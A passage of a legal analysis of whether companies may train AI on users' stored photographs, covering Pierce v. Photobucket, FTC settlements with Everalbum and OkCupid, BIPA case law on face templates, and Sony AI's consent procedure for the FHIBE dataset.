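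Refusing a training clause is harder for existing users than for new ones. Someone choosing a photo service can pick a different one. An existing user like Ruth would have to notice the change, download her photos and find somewhere else to keep them. If she does nothing, the company still has them.

### Photobucket's dormant accounts

*Pierce v. Photobucket*, in the federal court in Colorado, is the closest case so far. The law firm Olshan summarized the complaint for its clients in *Colorado Federal Court Allows Privacy and AI Training Claims to Proceed*. According to that summary, Photobucket once had more than 100 million users, who had uploaded over 13 billion pictures. Most users left after 2017, when the company began charging more than its competitors, but according to Eric Goldman's blog, Photobucket kept their photos.

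In 2024 Photobucket emailed the owners of these old accounts to ask whether to keep or delete the accounts. Even the link for deleting an account led to new Terms, which came with a biometric policy and had an arbitration clause that some older versions lacked. Photobucket claimed the right to "sell, lease, trade, or otherwise profit from" the biometric information of users who did not opt out within 45 days of 22 July. Illinois's biometric law prohibits companies from using such data in these ways, in the same words, and three of the four plaintiffs live in Illinois.

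Those three are Mac Pierce, an artist in Chicago, and Niki and Sean Hughes. The fourth, Valerie Cumming, lives in Iowa. They sued in December 2024, alleging among other things that the emails deceived people. They say Photobucket concealed both that users had to accept the biometric policy to get into their accounts and that it would start disclosing biometric data to outsiders after the 45 days.

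In a motion to dismiss, Photobucket (2025) argued that the dispute was hypothetical. It had given the plaintiffs sworn declarations that it had not licensed any images for biometric analysis or AI image generation and did not intend to. It also pointed out that Illinois's law excludes photographs from its definition of biometric identifiers, and that the plaintiffs did not accuse Photobucket itself of scanning anyone's face. It argued that the emails went out in May and June, before the new Terms took effect, and that the plaintiffs had not alleged that anyone following the links would have seen those Terms.

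### The March 2026 ruling

To sue in a federal court, a plaintiff has to show an injury that has already happened or is imminent. On 10 March 2026, Judge Philip Brimmer held that the plaintiffs could seek only equitable relief, meaning a court order such as a ban on selling the pictures, and not damages. This is reasonable for a plan that Photobucket says it never carried out, but it removes most of the financial pressure on the company.

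He then considered which plaintiffs had to arbitrate. That depended on whether each had accepted the 2024 Terms, and he looked first at the older Terms each had agreed to.

| Plaintiff | Terms accepted | Last use of the account | What those Terms said about changes | Bound by the 2024 Terms? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mac Pierce | 2008 | 2014 | "Continued use" means acceptance | No |
| Valerie Cumming | 2013 | 2013 or earlier | Using the site after a change means acceptance | No |
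| Niki Hughes | 2006 | 2011 or earlier | Users are "advised to periodically check the website" | Yes |
| Sean Hughes | None | Never had an account | Not applicable | No |

Pierce had not logged in for nearly ten years. Brimmer held that a reasonable person would not consider leaving photos in an abandoned account "continued use". He reached the same conclusion about Cumming, although the parties disagreed about when she had opened her account and last used it.

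Ms Hughes lost because the 2006 Terms advised users to check for changes, which Brimmer read as an obligation to keep up with new versions. The 2024 Terms treated anyone who did not opt out within 45 days as having accepted, and she had not opted out, so Photobucket could count her silence as agreement. Bloomberg Law's *Photobucket Can Arbitrate Some Claims in Biometric-Privacy Suit* (2026) describes this as constructive notice, meaning the law treats her as having known that Photobucket could impose new terms, whether or not she did.

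Mr Hughes, who appears in her pictures, had never agreed to any Terms. Brimmer held that Mr Hughes was also not a third-party beneficiary, which is someone outside a contract who is meant to benefit from it.

### Why did Ms Hughes lose?

Goldman's blog finds no meaningful difference between Pierce and Ms Hughes. Pierce's 2008 Terms also included a statement that it was important to review the agreement regularly, but the judge gave it no weight. The blog suggests two possible explanations but finds neither persuasive: Colorado law governed Pierce's agreement while California law governed Ms Hughes's, and she admitted receiving emails about the changes, though she had paid them little attention.

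The emails seem the better explanation, because someone who was emailed about new terms is in a different position from someone who would have had to visit an old website to learn of them. But the passages that the blog quotes rest on Ms Hughes's duty to check, not on the emails. Even if the emails had decided the matter, her case would support the company less than the Ninth Circuit's ruling on Tile does, because Tile's users opened the app after Tile had emailed them, whereas Ms Hughes did nothing.

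The blog also criticizes the court for citing no evidence of what reasonable consumers do. But the existing evidence does not help Photobucket. Hardly anyone opens the terms even when signing up, so it is hard to believe that a reasonable person keeps checking them for 13 years after she stops using the service.

Olshan tells its clients that merely keeping an account is not "continued use" and so does not bind users to amended terms. That holds for Pierce and Cumming, but Ms Hughes had also merely kept an account, and the judge held her to the new Terms. A company could read the ruling as an invitation to add a duty to check for changes to its Terms, then wait for inactive users to become bound. According to Goldman's blog, most judges would not allow this.

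The result also depends on very old records. In disputing the claim for breach of contract, Photobucket argued that the plaintiffs had failed to identify which version of its Terms bound them. But the company itself could not establish for certain when all three account holders had opened or last used their accounts. If permission to train depends on which Terms each user accepted, a company with 13 billion pictures would have to sort them by version and by date of last use before it trained on any of them.

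### A stay, and no answer on the biometric clause

Even Ms Hughes's case went only partly to arbitration, because the arbitration clause excludes intellectual property claims. The court keeps her claims under a copyright law that prohibits removing information such as the author's name from a work.

Brimmer then put everything outside the arbitration on hold. The plaintiffs' claims overlap substantially, and he saw a "potential for preclusive effect", according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *In complex decision, Judge Brimmer administratively closes lawsuit v. Photobucket* (2026). Preclusion means that a decision on an issue in one proceeding can prevent the parties from arguing it again in another. Goldman's blog expresses doubt that this justified the delay, because the arbitrator's decision will not bind the court on the claims of people who are not in the arbitration. The case is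 now administratively closed, but any party can ask to reopen it for good cause.

The ruling helped both sides, since most of the claims survived but nobody can pursue them in court for now. The 11 March entry in Law360's timeline of the case, *Pierce et al v. Photobucket, Inc*, is headed "Photobucket Can't Escape AI Training Suit", while Bloomberg Law's report the same day led with the company's right to arbitrate. In July 2026, *pierce v photobucket*, which collects posts on the case from the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, had nothing later than the March ruling.

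The judge did not decide whether the biometric clause was valid, but his reasoning has some bearing on the question because Photobucket introduced the arbitration clause and the biometric policy in the same way. If Pierce did not accept the new Terms by leaving his pictures where they were, it is hard to see how he could have accepted a biometric policy by doing so. Ms Hughes may have accepted a change to her contract, but that would not by itself show that she gave the written release that Illinois law requires.

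In August 2026, Photobucket promised never to train AI on users' pictures. This may make the case harder to continue, since the plaintiffs can now ask only for an order preventing that training. They could answer that the promise is part of Photobucket's Terms, which the company has changed repeatedly.

### Keep, delete or train

A defender of Photobucket could argue that it owed its former users very little. It had stored their pictures for years, often for free, and could presumably have closed the old accounts and erased everything. On this view, offering a choice between new terms and deletion was more generous than closing the accounts. Users had 45 days to object, and those who never answered at least kept their pictures.

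Nobody is entitled to free storage forever, but that doesn't explain why silence should lead to training. Photobucket could have kept the pictures of people who did not reply and left them out of any sale until their owners came back. Deleting someone's only copy of a family picture is irreversible, and so, for practical purposes, is training on it. Keeping the picture without training on it lets the owner choose either one later. Storing pictures that earn nothing would cost Photobucket money, but it could charge for storage or set a closing date, and neither requires anyone to license their face.

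Companies are in a stronger position with people who still use the service. In an earlier California case, described in Winston & Strawn's *class action against instagram following modifications to terms*, a user challenged new terms that gave Instagram the right to sublicense posts and removed some limits on its licence. The original terms allowed Instagram to make changes, and it published the new ones a month before they took effect. The court dismissed her claims without letting her amend them, reasoning that she had to accept the changes if she wanted to keep using Instagram.

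That reasoning works for someone who keeps posting, but less well for someone who returns only to download her old pictures, because logging in to do that is also "use". If Ruth hears about a training clause and logs in to get her pictures out, her login may count as accepting it. Security Boulevard's *TEGWAR, AI and the FTC* raises a similar problem with clauses that treat continued use as consent when people can see the new terms only by visiting the site. A company could easily avoid this by letting people download and delete their pictures under the old Terms.

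### Everalbum

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, has dealt with two companies that found a new use for stored photographs. Everalbum, a California company, ran Ever, an app for storing and organising pictures. In February 2017 it added "Friends", a feature that used face recognition to group pictures by the people in them. According to the FTC's complaint, announced in January 2021, Everalbum switched the feature on by default for all users of the mobile app.

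From May 2018, Everalbum let users in Illinois, Texas, Washington and the European Union choose whether to use face recognition. Everyone else got it automatically and could not turn it off until April 2019. Yet from July 2018 the company allegedly told users that it would apply face recognition only if they turned it on.

Everalbum also used the pictures to develop face recognition technology its users had not asked for. Between September 2017 and August 2019, it extracted millions of faces from their photographs and combined them with faces from public datasets to make four datasets for this purpose. It used technology from one of these in both the Friends feature and services it sold to businesses, although it did not give those businesses the users' pictures. The FTC also alleged that Everalbum had promised to delete the pictures of people who deactivated their accounts but had kept them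 indefinitely.

Under its settlement with the FTC, Everalbum had to delete the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts and the face templates of everyone who had not expressly consented. It also had to delete any face recognition models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos. If it sold software to consumers in future, it would need their express consent before using their biometric information to make face templates or develop face recognition. The FTC finalised the settlement by four votes to none.

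Under the order, Everalbum could keep the template of a user who had expressly consented, because each template corresponds to one person. It had to delete the models even if some users had agreed, presumably because a single model combines what it learned from all users.

The order also made no exception for models developed before the alleged false statement about activation. Everalbum began building its datasets ten months before July 2018, when it allegedly began telling users that face recognition was off unless they turned it on. The lack of an exception might suggest that the FTC objected to the new use of the photos as well as to the false statement, but Everalbum agreed to the order, so no court had to decide whether the law required such a broad remedy.

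### OkCupid and Clarifai

The dating site OkCupid gave nearly three million user photographs, with data on users' locations and demographics, to Clarifai, a company that develops face recognition. OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai, and in 2014 its founder, Matthew Zeiler, wrote to one of them that OkCupid "must have a HUGE amount of awesome data for this". There was no formal agreement and no limit on what Clarifai could do with the pictures, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). OkCupid did not tell its users or let them opt out, and Clarifai was not one of the kinds of business with which OkCupid's privacy policy said it would share personal data.

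The FTC began investigating after a newspaper report in 2019, and in 2022 it went to court to make Match, OkCupid's parent company, hand over documents. It announced a proposed settlement on 30 March 2026, twelve years after the transfer. OkCupid and Match neither admitted nor denied the allegations. They paid no fine, because the FTC cannot impose one for a first violation of this kind, though it can seek penalties if a company later breaks an order.

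The proposed order is narrower than Everalbum's. For 20 years, it would prohibit the companies from misrepresenting how they collect, use, share and delete personal data, including photographs. According to Biometric Update's *FTC order bars OkCupid from misleading users about biometric data sharing*, they would also have to keep records for ten years and submit a compliance report after the first year. But they wouldn't have to notify the people whose pictures they shared, or set up the kind of privacy programme the FTC has often required. The order also has no equivalent of Everalbum's duty to get express consent.

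Clarifai, which the FTC did not accuse of wrongdoing, certified on 7 April that it had deleted the photographs. It told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, that it had also deleted any models trained on them and had not shared the data with anyone. Trahan called this a step in the right direction but said the FTC should never have settled for less. Clarifai did not say how long it had used the models, and few of the users pictured would have known to ask. Deleting the models does not undo any effects of their earlier use.

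### Companies that disclose the change

Both cases rest on deception. Everalbum allegedly said that face recognition was off when it was on, and OkCupid allegedly shared pictures that it had promised not to share. Neither case shows what happens if a company announces in its Terms that it will train on pictures it already has and then does so, because that company has told the truth, at least to anyone who reads them.

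If deception were the only test, companies would do best to promise as little as possible. The FTC had a case against OkCupid partly because the company's privacy policy was specific. If the policy had allowed sharing with "partners, for research and development", the case would have been much weaker, although users would have been no better informed.

The FTC can also act against unfair practices, even if they deceive no one. In February 2024 it warned that a company might be acting unfairly or deceptively if it began using people's data for AI training and told them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment to its terms of service or privacy policy", as Security Boulevard reports. In 2023 the FTC settled with 1Health, a genetic testing company, over retroactive privacy policy changes about sharing customers' data with third parties. That case is closer to a retroactive training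 clause than Everalbum or OkCupid, but it was also a settlement.

Photobucket could argue that the change wasn't "surreptitious", because it emailed its users and listed the sale of pictures and the measurement of faces among the highlights. The FTC would then have to rely on unfairness alone. Under federal law, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and if the benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh that injury. Pierce, who had not opened his account since 2014, could more easily claim that he couldn't reasonably have avoided the change than someone who had read the email. The FTC would also have to explain why training on one person's holiday pictures is a substantial injury. It could argue that a small harm to millions of people is substantial.

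It is unclear whether the FTC still holds the view in its 2024 warning. The warning was guidance, not a rule, so companies face no penalty merely for disregarding it. The agency's leadership has also changed since then, with Andrew Ferguson becoming chair in 2025. The OkCupid settlement was the first privacy case of its type under him, but it is little evidence of the FTC's current view because OkCupid had not amended its policy to permit the transfer. The FTC could still bring an unfairness case without the warning, since its authority comes from the statute.

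In Europe, rewriting the Terms does not by itself change what a company may do with old data. Under the GDPR's principle of purpose limitation, a company must collect personal data for specified and explicit purposes and may not later use it in a way incompatible with them. Unless it gets fresh consent for a new purpose, it usually has to consider how closely the purposes are linked, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect people, and what safeguards exist. On most of these points, a tool that sorts Ruth's album would do better than an image generator for other customers, as it would under Llewellyn's test. But purpose limitation doesn't always require consent. The Cologne court let Meta train on posts from before its first announcement, partly because the people who posted them could object.

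### What would settle the point

No court in these American cases has ruled on whether a user who clearly agreed to a retroactive training clause has given valid permission. A suit against Meta might come closer to such a ruling. The plaintiffs allege that Meta illegally harvested facial data from Facebook and Instagram users to train AI models. In November 2026 Meta asked a federal judge in Illinois to dismiss the case, according to Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims*. Meta argues that the plaintiffs cannot show that it used their particular photos, and that Illinois's biometric law exempts the company because it has a financial services subsidiary. If the judge accepts either argument, the case could end without a decision about consent.

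A more useful case would have simpler facts. Suppose Ruth uploaded her pictures in 2015, under Terms that covered only storage and display. In 2027 she opens the app and sees a full-screen notice that the company wants to train an image generator on the pictures already in her account. She clicks "I agree", the company trains the model, and she sues. Neither side could dispute that she saw the notice or that the company used her pictures. The court would have to decide whether her click extended the licence to training on pictures she had uploaded for another purpose, and whether it also counted as privacy consent.

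The answer might depend on what would have happened if she had clicked "No". If she could have kept her account and her pictures, the company would have a good argument that she made a real choice, and it would be hard to argue that the age of the pictures should matter. If she would have lost twelve years of photographs, a court might still find a valid change to the contract, as the California court did for Instagram, but it would have much more reason to doubt that she freely gave privacy consent.

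Such a case would also have to stay out of arbitration. Ruth might have opted out of the arbitration clause in time, but few people do. A state attorney general or the FTC could bring the case instead, since a user's agreement to arbitrate does not bind a government agency. But the agency would have to take the case to judgment, and the FTC settled both Everalbum and OkCupid.

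## Does training an image generator on faces use biometric data?

If training on Tom's picture uses biometric data, a company needs his written release in Illinois and may need his explicit consent in Europe. If it doesn't, the picture is ordinary personal data. In Europe the company could then rely on legitimate interest, as Meta did in Cologne, and in Illinois Tom could not claim the $1,000 or $5,000 available under the biometric law. The answer depends on what programs do with a face between the upload and the finished model, and on how each law defines biometric data.

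### Where a face template can appear

Companies rarely publish their full training process. The table follows common practice.

| Step | What the program computes | Does it compute a face template? |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting and cropping faces | A box around each face | No |
| Aligning the crops | The positions of the eyes, nose and mouth | Not usually, though these are measurements of a face |
| Filtering | A score or code for the whole picture | Only if the filter looks for particular people |
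| Removing duplicates | A code or list of numbers for the whole picture | Only if it groups pictures by person |
| Captioning | A sentence describing the picture | No, but the caption may contain a name |
| Ordinary diffusion training | A compressed picture, an estimate of the noise and small changes to the parameters | No |
| Training or running a generator that keeps a person's identity | Usually a list of numbers from a face-recognition program | Usually yes |

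A face detector can find a face in Ruth's picnic photograph, but it can't tell whose it is. A program that removes duplicates would find two copies of the photograph, but it usually wouldn't match Tom at the picnic with Tom in a passport booth. To limit how many pictures of Tom are used to train the model, a developer would need face recognition.

Protecting people can also require templates. If Tom objected to training and sent in one photograph of himself, the company could search for untagged pictures of him by computing a template of every face it held, which would mean scanning everyone else's face as well.

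In ordinary diffusion training, the program scores the model only on how well it estimates the noise. Some developers of portrait tools add a second term, which penalises the model if the face stops looking like the same person:

L = ‖ε − ε̂‖² + λ(1 − cos θ)

The first term is the usual error. In the second, θ is the angle between the template of the original face and the template of the model's version of it, and λ sets the term's weight. If the two templates point in the same direction, cos θ is 1 and the second term is zero. A developer who trains this way on Tom's picture has to compute a template of his face.

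Other tools, such as InstantID (2024), take a template as an input. The user supplies one photograph, a face-recognition program turns it into a template, which is a list of numbers, and the generator uses the template to draw the same person in a new scene. To train such a tool, the developer needs templates of the faces in the training pictures, so it would be hard to argue that the training involves no biometric data.

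### Learning what faces look like

A face template is useful because it differs from person to person. An ordinary image generator mostly learns what faces have in common, such as how shadows fall beside a nose.

Zahra Kadkhodaie and colleagues showed the difference in an experiment published in 2023. They trained pairs of diffusion models on sets of face photographs, with no picture in both models' sets. When the sets were small, each model reproduced pictures from its own set. With 100,000 pictures in each set, two models that started from the same noise produced almost the same face. That face could hardly be a copy of a training picture, since the models shared none.

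Finished models also have too little room to store everyone's template. Meta trained its Emu generator on 1.1 billion captioned pictures, according to the Russian news report *Загрузили фото в соцсеть?* (Antipov, 2026). A generator trained on that many pictures, with 3 billion parameters of two bytes each, would have about 5.5 bytes per picture. A template of 512 numbers, stored at the same precision, takes up 1,024 bytes, so the model could hold templates for at most about one picture in 190, even if it held nothing else. It could still hold a lot of information about a few people.

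### When models reproduce real people

The best-known evidence that image generators copy their training pictures comes from a 2023 study by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues. They took 350,000 of the most duplicated pictures in the training data of Stable Diffusion, an early public generator, and had the model produce 500 images from each caption. An automatic test found 94 near-copies, or about one for every 3,700 pictures they tried. More than half of the pictures they recovered showed a recognisable person. The rate is probably much lower for a picture that appears only once, like Ruth's photograph of Tom.

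In 2025 Tony Bonnaire and colleagues studied when copying starts by training diffusion models on different numbers of celebrity photographs. The models could generate convincing new faces after about the same amount of training, regardless of the number of photographs. Copying began later, after a delay that grew in proportion to that number. A developer with a large, varied dataset can therefore avoid most copying by stopping training early enough. The result may not carry over fully to commercial generators, because the experiment used small greyscale pictures, while commercial generators train on captioned images, some of which may appear hundreds of times in the data.

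Antipov reports that Meta fine-tuned Emu on a few thousand carefully chosen images after the main training. The result above also suggests that Emu would be more likely to memorise a self-portrait in that small set than one among the 1.1 billion images in the main training, although this depends on how long the fine-tuning lasted.

A generator can depict a real person without copying any photograph. If it was trained on thousands of captioned pictures of a film star, it can draw her in places she has never been, and a face-recognition program would probably match the result to her. So its parameters contain information specific to her. But the generator produces her face from her name, which is the reverse of face recognition. Plaintiffs and developers both tend to overstate how obvious it is whether the law should treat the two alike.

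For people who aren't famous, the likeness usually comes from a picture supplied when someone uses the model. In July 2026 Meta released Muse Image with a feature that let people put any adult with a public Instagram account in a generated picture by tagging the account. Meta did not notify the people pictured, who had to opt out if they objected, according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026). Meta withdrew the feature within days.

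### What counts as biometric data

The GDPR defines biometric data as the result of "specific technical processing" of a person's characteristics that allows or confirms their unique identification. Under Recital 51, part of its preamble, photographs are covered only when processed through "specific technical means allowing the unique identification or authentication" of someone. Neither storing Ruth's picture of Tom nor adding noise to it meets this definition.

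A face template that a company uses only to remove repeated faces is a harder case. It allows identification, so it seems to be biometric data. But Article 9's ban depends on the purpose of the processing, and the company could argue that it wanted a balanced dataset and wasn't trying to identify anyone. A regulator could answer that deciding whether two pictures show the same person already singles that person out.

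Illinois's BIPA defines biometric identifiers by a list, with no test of purpose. The list includes a "scan of hand or face geometry" and excludes photographs. A second category, biometric information, covers information based on an identifier and used to identify someone, but not information derived from excluded items such as photographs. Google argued in *Rivera v. Google* (2017) that a template made from a photograph was therefore excluded. The court disagreed, because a scan of face geometry is itself an identifier, whether the program scans a person or a picture of one. So developers can keep photographs under BIPA, but the exclusion does not protect them if they scan the faces.

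Some other American definitions come closer to covering the photograph itself. Washington's health data law counts images of faces from which someone could extract a template, if the data identifies a consumer. California's privacy law has similar wording, but its definition covers the data only if the company uses it, or intends to use it, to establish identity. Texas, as described earlier, exempts most AI training from its biometric law, so its definition rarely matters for training a generator.

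### Numbers that cannot identify anyone

Clayton Zellmer never used Facebook, but his friends uploaded photographs of him. He sued under BIPA over Tag Suggestions, which offered to label people in users' pictures. In *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024), Judge Ryan Nelson described how the feature worked. The software found, cropped, centred and scaled each face, then converted the result into a list of numbers called a face signature. It compared the signature with stored templates of the uploader's friends who had turned face recognition on. The signature existed for a fraction of a second before the software deleted it.

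The trial judge had ruled for Meta on the ground that the company could not possibly get consent from every stranger in a photograph. The Ninth Circuit rejected that reasoning because BIPA protects "a person's or a customer's" biometric data. The law therefore covers people who have no relationship with the company, even if this makes a product impractical. The ruling is the clearest statement so far that Tom has rights of his own, and it undermines any argument that AI developers can skip consent because there are too many people to ask.

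Zellmer still lost. Nelson held that a biometric identifier must be able to identify someone, because that is what "identifier" means and because everything on the statute's list is unique to a person. Zellmer had argued that the legislature required identification only in its definition of biometric information, and had presumably left it out of the definition of biometric identifier on purpose. Several courts have rejected that argument, though it is a respectable one. On the evidence before the court, nobody could recover information about a person from a face signature, so the signature could not identify anyone.

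This description is slightly odd, because the numbers helped Facebook recognise people. However, they worked only for users whose templates Facebook had stored, and it had no template of Zellmer. In 2021 a judge had approved Facebook's $650 million settlement with Illinois users over the same feature, but Zellmer, a non-user, got nothing, although his face went through most of the same steps.

*Zellmer* probably helps the developer of an ordinary image generator. While the model trains on Tom's picture, it computes intermediate numbers that depend on the shape of his face, uses them to adjust its parameters, and then discards the numbers. They are more like a face signature than a stored template, and ordinarily nothing compares them with anyone's template.

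Other judges have ruled differently. In *Hartman v. Meta*, a 2024 case about filters that add rabbit ears or whiskers to users' faces, the Southern District of Illinois refused to dismiss a BIPA claim. It reasoned that the software had to locate each user's features and the resulting measurements were "intrinsically unique and could plausibly be used to identify them". *Augmented Reality Filters May Violate Privacy Law*, on Eric Goldman's blog, criticizes this use of a biometric law against a harmless toy. If the judge's reasoning is right, even aligning face crops before training could count as a scan.

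The stage of each case explains part of the difference. In *Hartman* the judge had to assume that the plaintiffs' factual claims were true, whereas in *Zellmer* the parties had already exchanged evidence. Even then, evidence may not settle the matter. In 2026 a federal judge in California let an Illinois woman continue with a voiceprint claim against Meta because the parties still disputed whether it had obtained her recordings in a way that could identify her, according to Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims*.

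Filtering and removing duplicates look safer. In *Martell v. X Corp* (2024), a man who had uploaded a photograph to X sued over PhotoDNA, a program that computes a code called a hash for each picture and checks it against a list of known abuse images. The Northern District of Illinois dismissed the claim. *Will Biometric Privacy Laws Undermine the Fight Against CSAM?* (2024), also on Goldman's blog, quotes the court's requirement that he allege the program "scanned individuals' face geometry and not just that it scanned a photo". *Illinois Federal Court Dismisses BIPA Suit Against X*, on the law firm Covington & Burling's blog Inside Privacy, reports that he also had not alleged that the hashes could identify the people pictured.

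### The Diversity in Faces suits

Lawsuits over IBM's Diversity in Faces dataset seemed likely to produce a ruling on training. IBM took photographs that people had posted on Flickr, a photo-sharing site, and allegedly added measurements of the facial features shown in them. In 2019 it released the dataset to researchers who wanted to make face recognition less biased. In 2020 Illinois residents whose pictures were in the dataset sued IBM, FaceFirst, Microsoft, Amazon and Google under BIPA.

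None of the suits produced such a ruling. According to Inside Privacy, the cases against IBM and FaceFirst ended by agreement, and judges ruled for Microsoft, Amazon and Google before trial. The judges did so because BIPA does not apply to conduct outside Illinois, and they found that the relevant events had not happened primarily and substantially in the state. The judge in Microsoft's case thought that even storing the dataset on a server in Illinois would not have been enough.

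The plaintiffs also claimed that Microsoft and Amazon had profited unjustly from their data. The courts rejected this because employees had not used the facial measurements or trained face recognition on the dataset. We can therefore infer little from the rulings about a company that did train on such data.

Geography could matter a lot for image generators, which developers often train far from the people in the pictures. A photo service that accepted Ruth's uploads from Chicago has a closer connection to Illinois than Microsoft had through strangers' photos on Flickr. A developer that bought a finished dataset from that service would be in a position closer to Microsoft's, and Tom would probably have more trouble than Ruth showing that he had any dealings with that developer.

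### Which suits are about training?

People have filed several BIPA suits against AI companies since then. Most of the 2026 suits concern what happens when someone uploads a picture, which would be an issue even if the company never trained on the picture.

| Suit | What the plaintiffs allege about faces | Do they allege training? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | It took face geometry from pictures on the internet to build DALL-E | Yes |
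| Meta, September 2026 | It extracted biometric data to develop face recognition and image generators | Yes |
| Google's Gemini, March 2026 | It scanned faces in pictures that users asked it to edit | Not in the reported claims |
| Grok, October 2026 | It captured and kept faceprints from users' selfies | Not in the reported claims |
| Anthropic's Claude, November 2026 | It collected face data while checking a user's identity | Not in the reported claims |

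The OpenAI claim was part of a wider suit about data collection. According to Knowing Machines' *P.M. v. OpenAI*, some plaintiffs, who lived in Illinois, alleged that OpenAI's image generator DALL-E could not exist without their facial geometry. That would be true only if learning to draw faces amounted to scanning them, which is disputed. The plaintiffs dropped the case in September 2023, so no judge ruled on it.

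Sumsub's *Meta Faces Lawsuit Over Alleged Biometric Data Collection* (2026) reports that two fathers, Francisco Alvarez of Illinois and Jeremy Wahl of California, sued Meta along with a child of each. Their law firm, Wexler Boley & Elgersma (2026), describes a proposed national class of anyone in the United States whose image was uploaded to Facebook or Instagram since September 2021. The class would also include people whose pictures were submitted to Meta's image models in prompts. Tom would belong to it if Ruth had posted his picture on Facebook or Instagram.

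Part of the complaint concerns NameTag, a face-recognition feature that Meta was developing for its smart glasses. In June 2026 researchers found three models in the Meta AI app, which people had installed more than 50 million times, that detected a face, cropped it and converted it into a biometric representation. Meta removed the components after the researchers published their findings, and says it never released NameTag to users and had not decided whether to. These models do compute templates, but according to Antipov, the complaint acknowledges that Meta has not disclosed whether it used Facebook or Instagram pictures for NameTag.

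For Emu and Muse Image, there is less doubt that Meta trains on pictures from its platforms, since it told European users that it would, but more doubt about whether this produces biometric data. The plaintiffs argue that the trained models retain identity-related information about faces in their mathematical representations. That seems too broad for a picture used only once in training. It is more plausible for someone who appears in many captioned pictures, and very plausible if Meta used templates to make generated faces resemble real people.

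Law360 reports a November motion to dismiss that appears to be in this suit. Meta's argument that the plaintiffs cannot show it used their photographs is awkward, because Meta controls the records that would show whether it did. It could search its training data for copies of the plaintiffs' pictures by comparing hashes, without scanning any faces.

Meta's other argument, about its financial services subsidiary, relies on a BIPA exemption for financial institutions covered by a federal privacy law. The law firm Dorsey says recent developments under this exemption create uncertainty for companies outside the financial industry. If owning such a subsidiary were enough to qualify, many of the companies that hold the most pictures could escape BIPA by processing some payments. The legislature presumably did not intend that, but the statute's wording may still give Meta an argument.

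The Gemini plaintiff, John Adams, uploaded a close-up of his face in late 2025 and asked for a professional profile picture with a suit and tidier hair, the Illinois radio station Cities 92.9 reports. Cesar Padilla asked Grok for a professional headshot, among other images, according to MediaPost's *Grok Sued Over Biometric Privacy* (2026). Each program had to keep the man recognisable. A convincing headshot does not show whether the company did this with a template or with a general image model that works from the picture and never runs face recognition.

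Identification is much less in doubt in the Claude suit. José Enrique Ortiz Colón says that Anthropic made him upload his driving licence to recover his account and then photographed him through his device's camera. He complains that it did not tell him how long it would keep the data, according to Sostav's *Claude обвинили в незаконном сборе биометрических данных пользователей* (2026). Anthropic had changed its privacy policy that summer to cover such checks. Constantin's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* (2026) describes them as affecting only some users. If the company compared his face with his licence, it did so to establish who he was, so a ruling in his favour would do almost nothing to settle whether training on faces uses biometric data.

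The same is true of a suit over face recognition in Apple's Photos app. A judge certified three classes of iPhone users in that suit in June 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple iPhone Users Win Class Certification for Biometric Suit* (2026).

### What would decide the point

The most useful evidence would be the code and logs from the training process. They would show whether any step ran a face-recognition program on the pictures, including steps that engineers may not consider training, such as balancing the dataset or testing whether the model's output resembled real people. If any step did, the developer would have a hard time denying that it had scanned faces. Otherwise, the plaintiffs would have to argue that the generator itself scans faces.

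A court would also need to know what the company kept. Templates stored on a server for a year with account names are very different from numbers deleted within a fraction of a second. Deletion isn't a complete defence, because BIPA covers collecting biometric data as well as possessing it. But in *Zellmer*, the court reasoned that the signatures could not identify anyone partly because they existed so briefly.

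Experts could test whether the remaining numbers can identify people. They could take two photographs of each of 1,000 volunteers, run one of each pair through the company's system, and try to match the stored results to the other photographs. Guessing would match about one person correctly. If the experts matched 900, the company could hardly claim that the numbers cannot identify people.

Such a test would not be enough, since the original photographs would pass it too and BIPA excludes photographs. The court would still have to decide whether the company had turned the pictures into a scan of face geometry or had only stored them in another form. Unlike a list of 512 numbers from a face-recognition program, the compressed grid used in diffusion training looks like another form of the picture, because a program can turn it back into something very close to the original.

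The experts could test the finished model by prompting it with the plaintiffs' names and original captions, then checking whether the generated faces matched the plaintiffs' faces more often than strangers'. They would need to test each model separately, because Emu might pass while a portrait tool trained on the same pictures failed.

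## What valid consent to face training would take in practice

The most carefully documented attempt to get consent for pictures of faces comes from Sony AI. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes FHIBE, a dataset of 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people, taken in 81 countries and territories. Developers can use it to test whether a vision system works equally well for different people, but they may train on it only to build methods for detecting or reducing bias. The consent therefore doesn't cover ordinary training, but a company that wanted such consent could copy most of Sony AI's procedure.

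### How Sony asked

Sony hired data vendors to recruit adults who would send in pictures of themselves. The *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) states that the invitation had to explain the project's goal and the range of pay. It also had to warn people that their pictures would be public and that strangers might misuse them, for example in deepfakes. Participants took a short English test, because all the documents were in English, and then signed a consent form electronically. If a picture showed two people, both had to sign. Vendors could not reward people for recruiting their friends.

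Everyone received at least the local minimum wage for the estimated time, and the median payment to people in the pictures was 12 times that minimum.

Participants can withdraw while the dataset is available and keep their payment. Sony has arranged to handle requests within 30 days. It then publishes a new version without the pictures and emails everyone who downloaded the old one, telling them to delete it. But withdrawal does not affect software that others have already derived from the pictures, and participants agreed to this when they signed.

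Bystanders had not signed anything, so Sony used an image generator to paint over them, along with details such as licence plates, and then checked every picture by hand. About 10 per cent of the pictures needed some repair. The generator was a version of Stable Diffusion, which its developers had trained on pictures from the web without asking the people in them.

Sony's checks show how much can go wrong even when a company pays people and gives them a proper form. The vendors delivered 28,703 pictures, and Sony rejected 5,855 of them, about a fifth, because of problems with consent or copyright forms. It removed another 3,848 because it suspected that the sender was not the person pictured. In a final manual check of 400 remaining people, it found pictures of 14 of them online and removed those people too. At that rate, a dataset of a million people would include about 35,000 whose pictures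 might have been sent by someone else.

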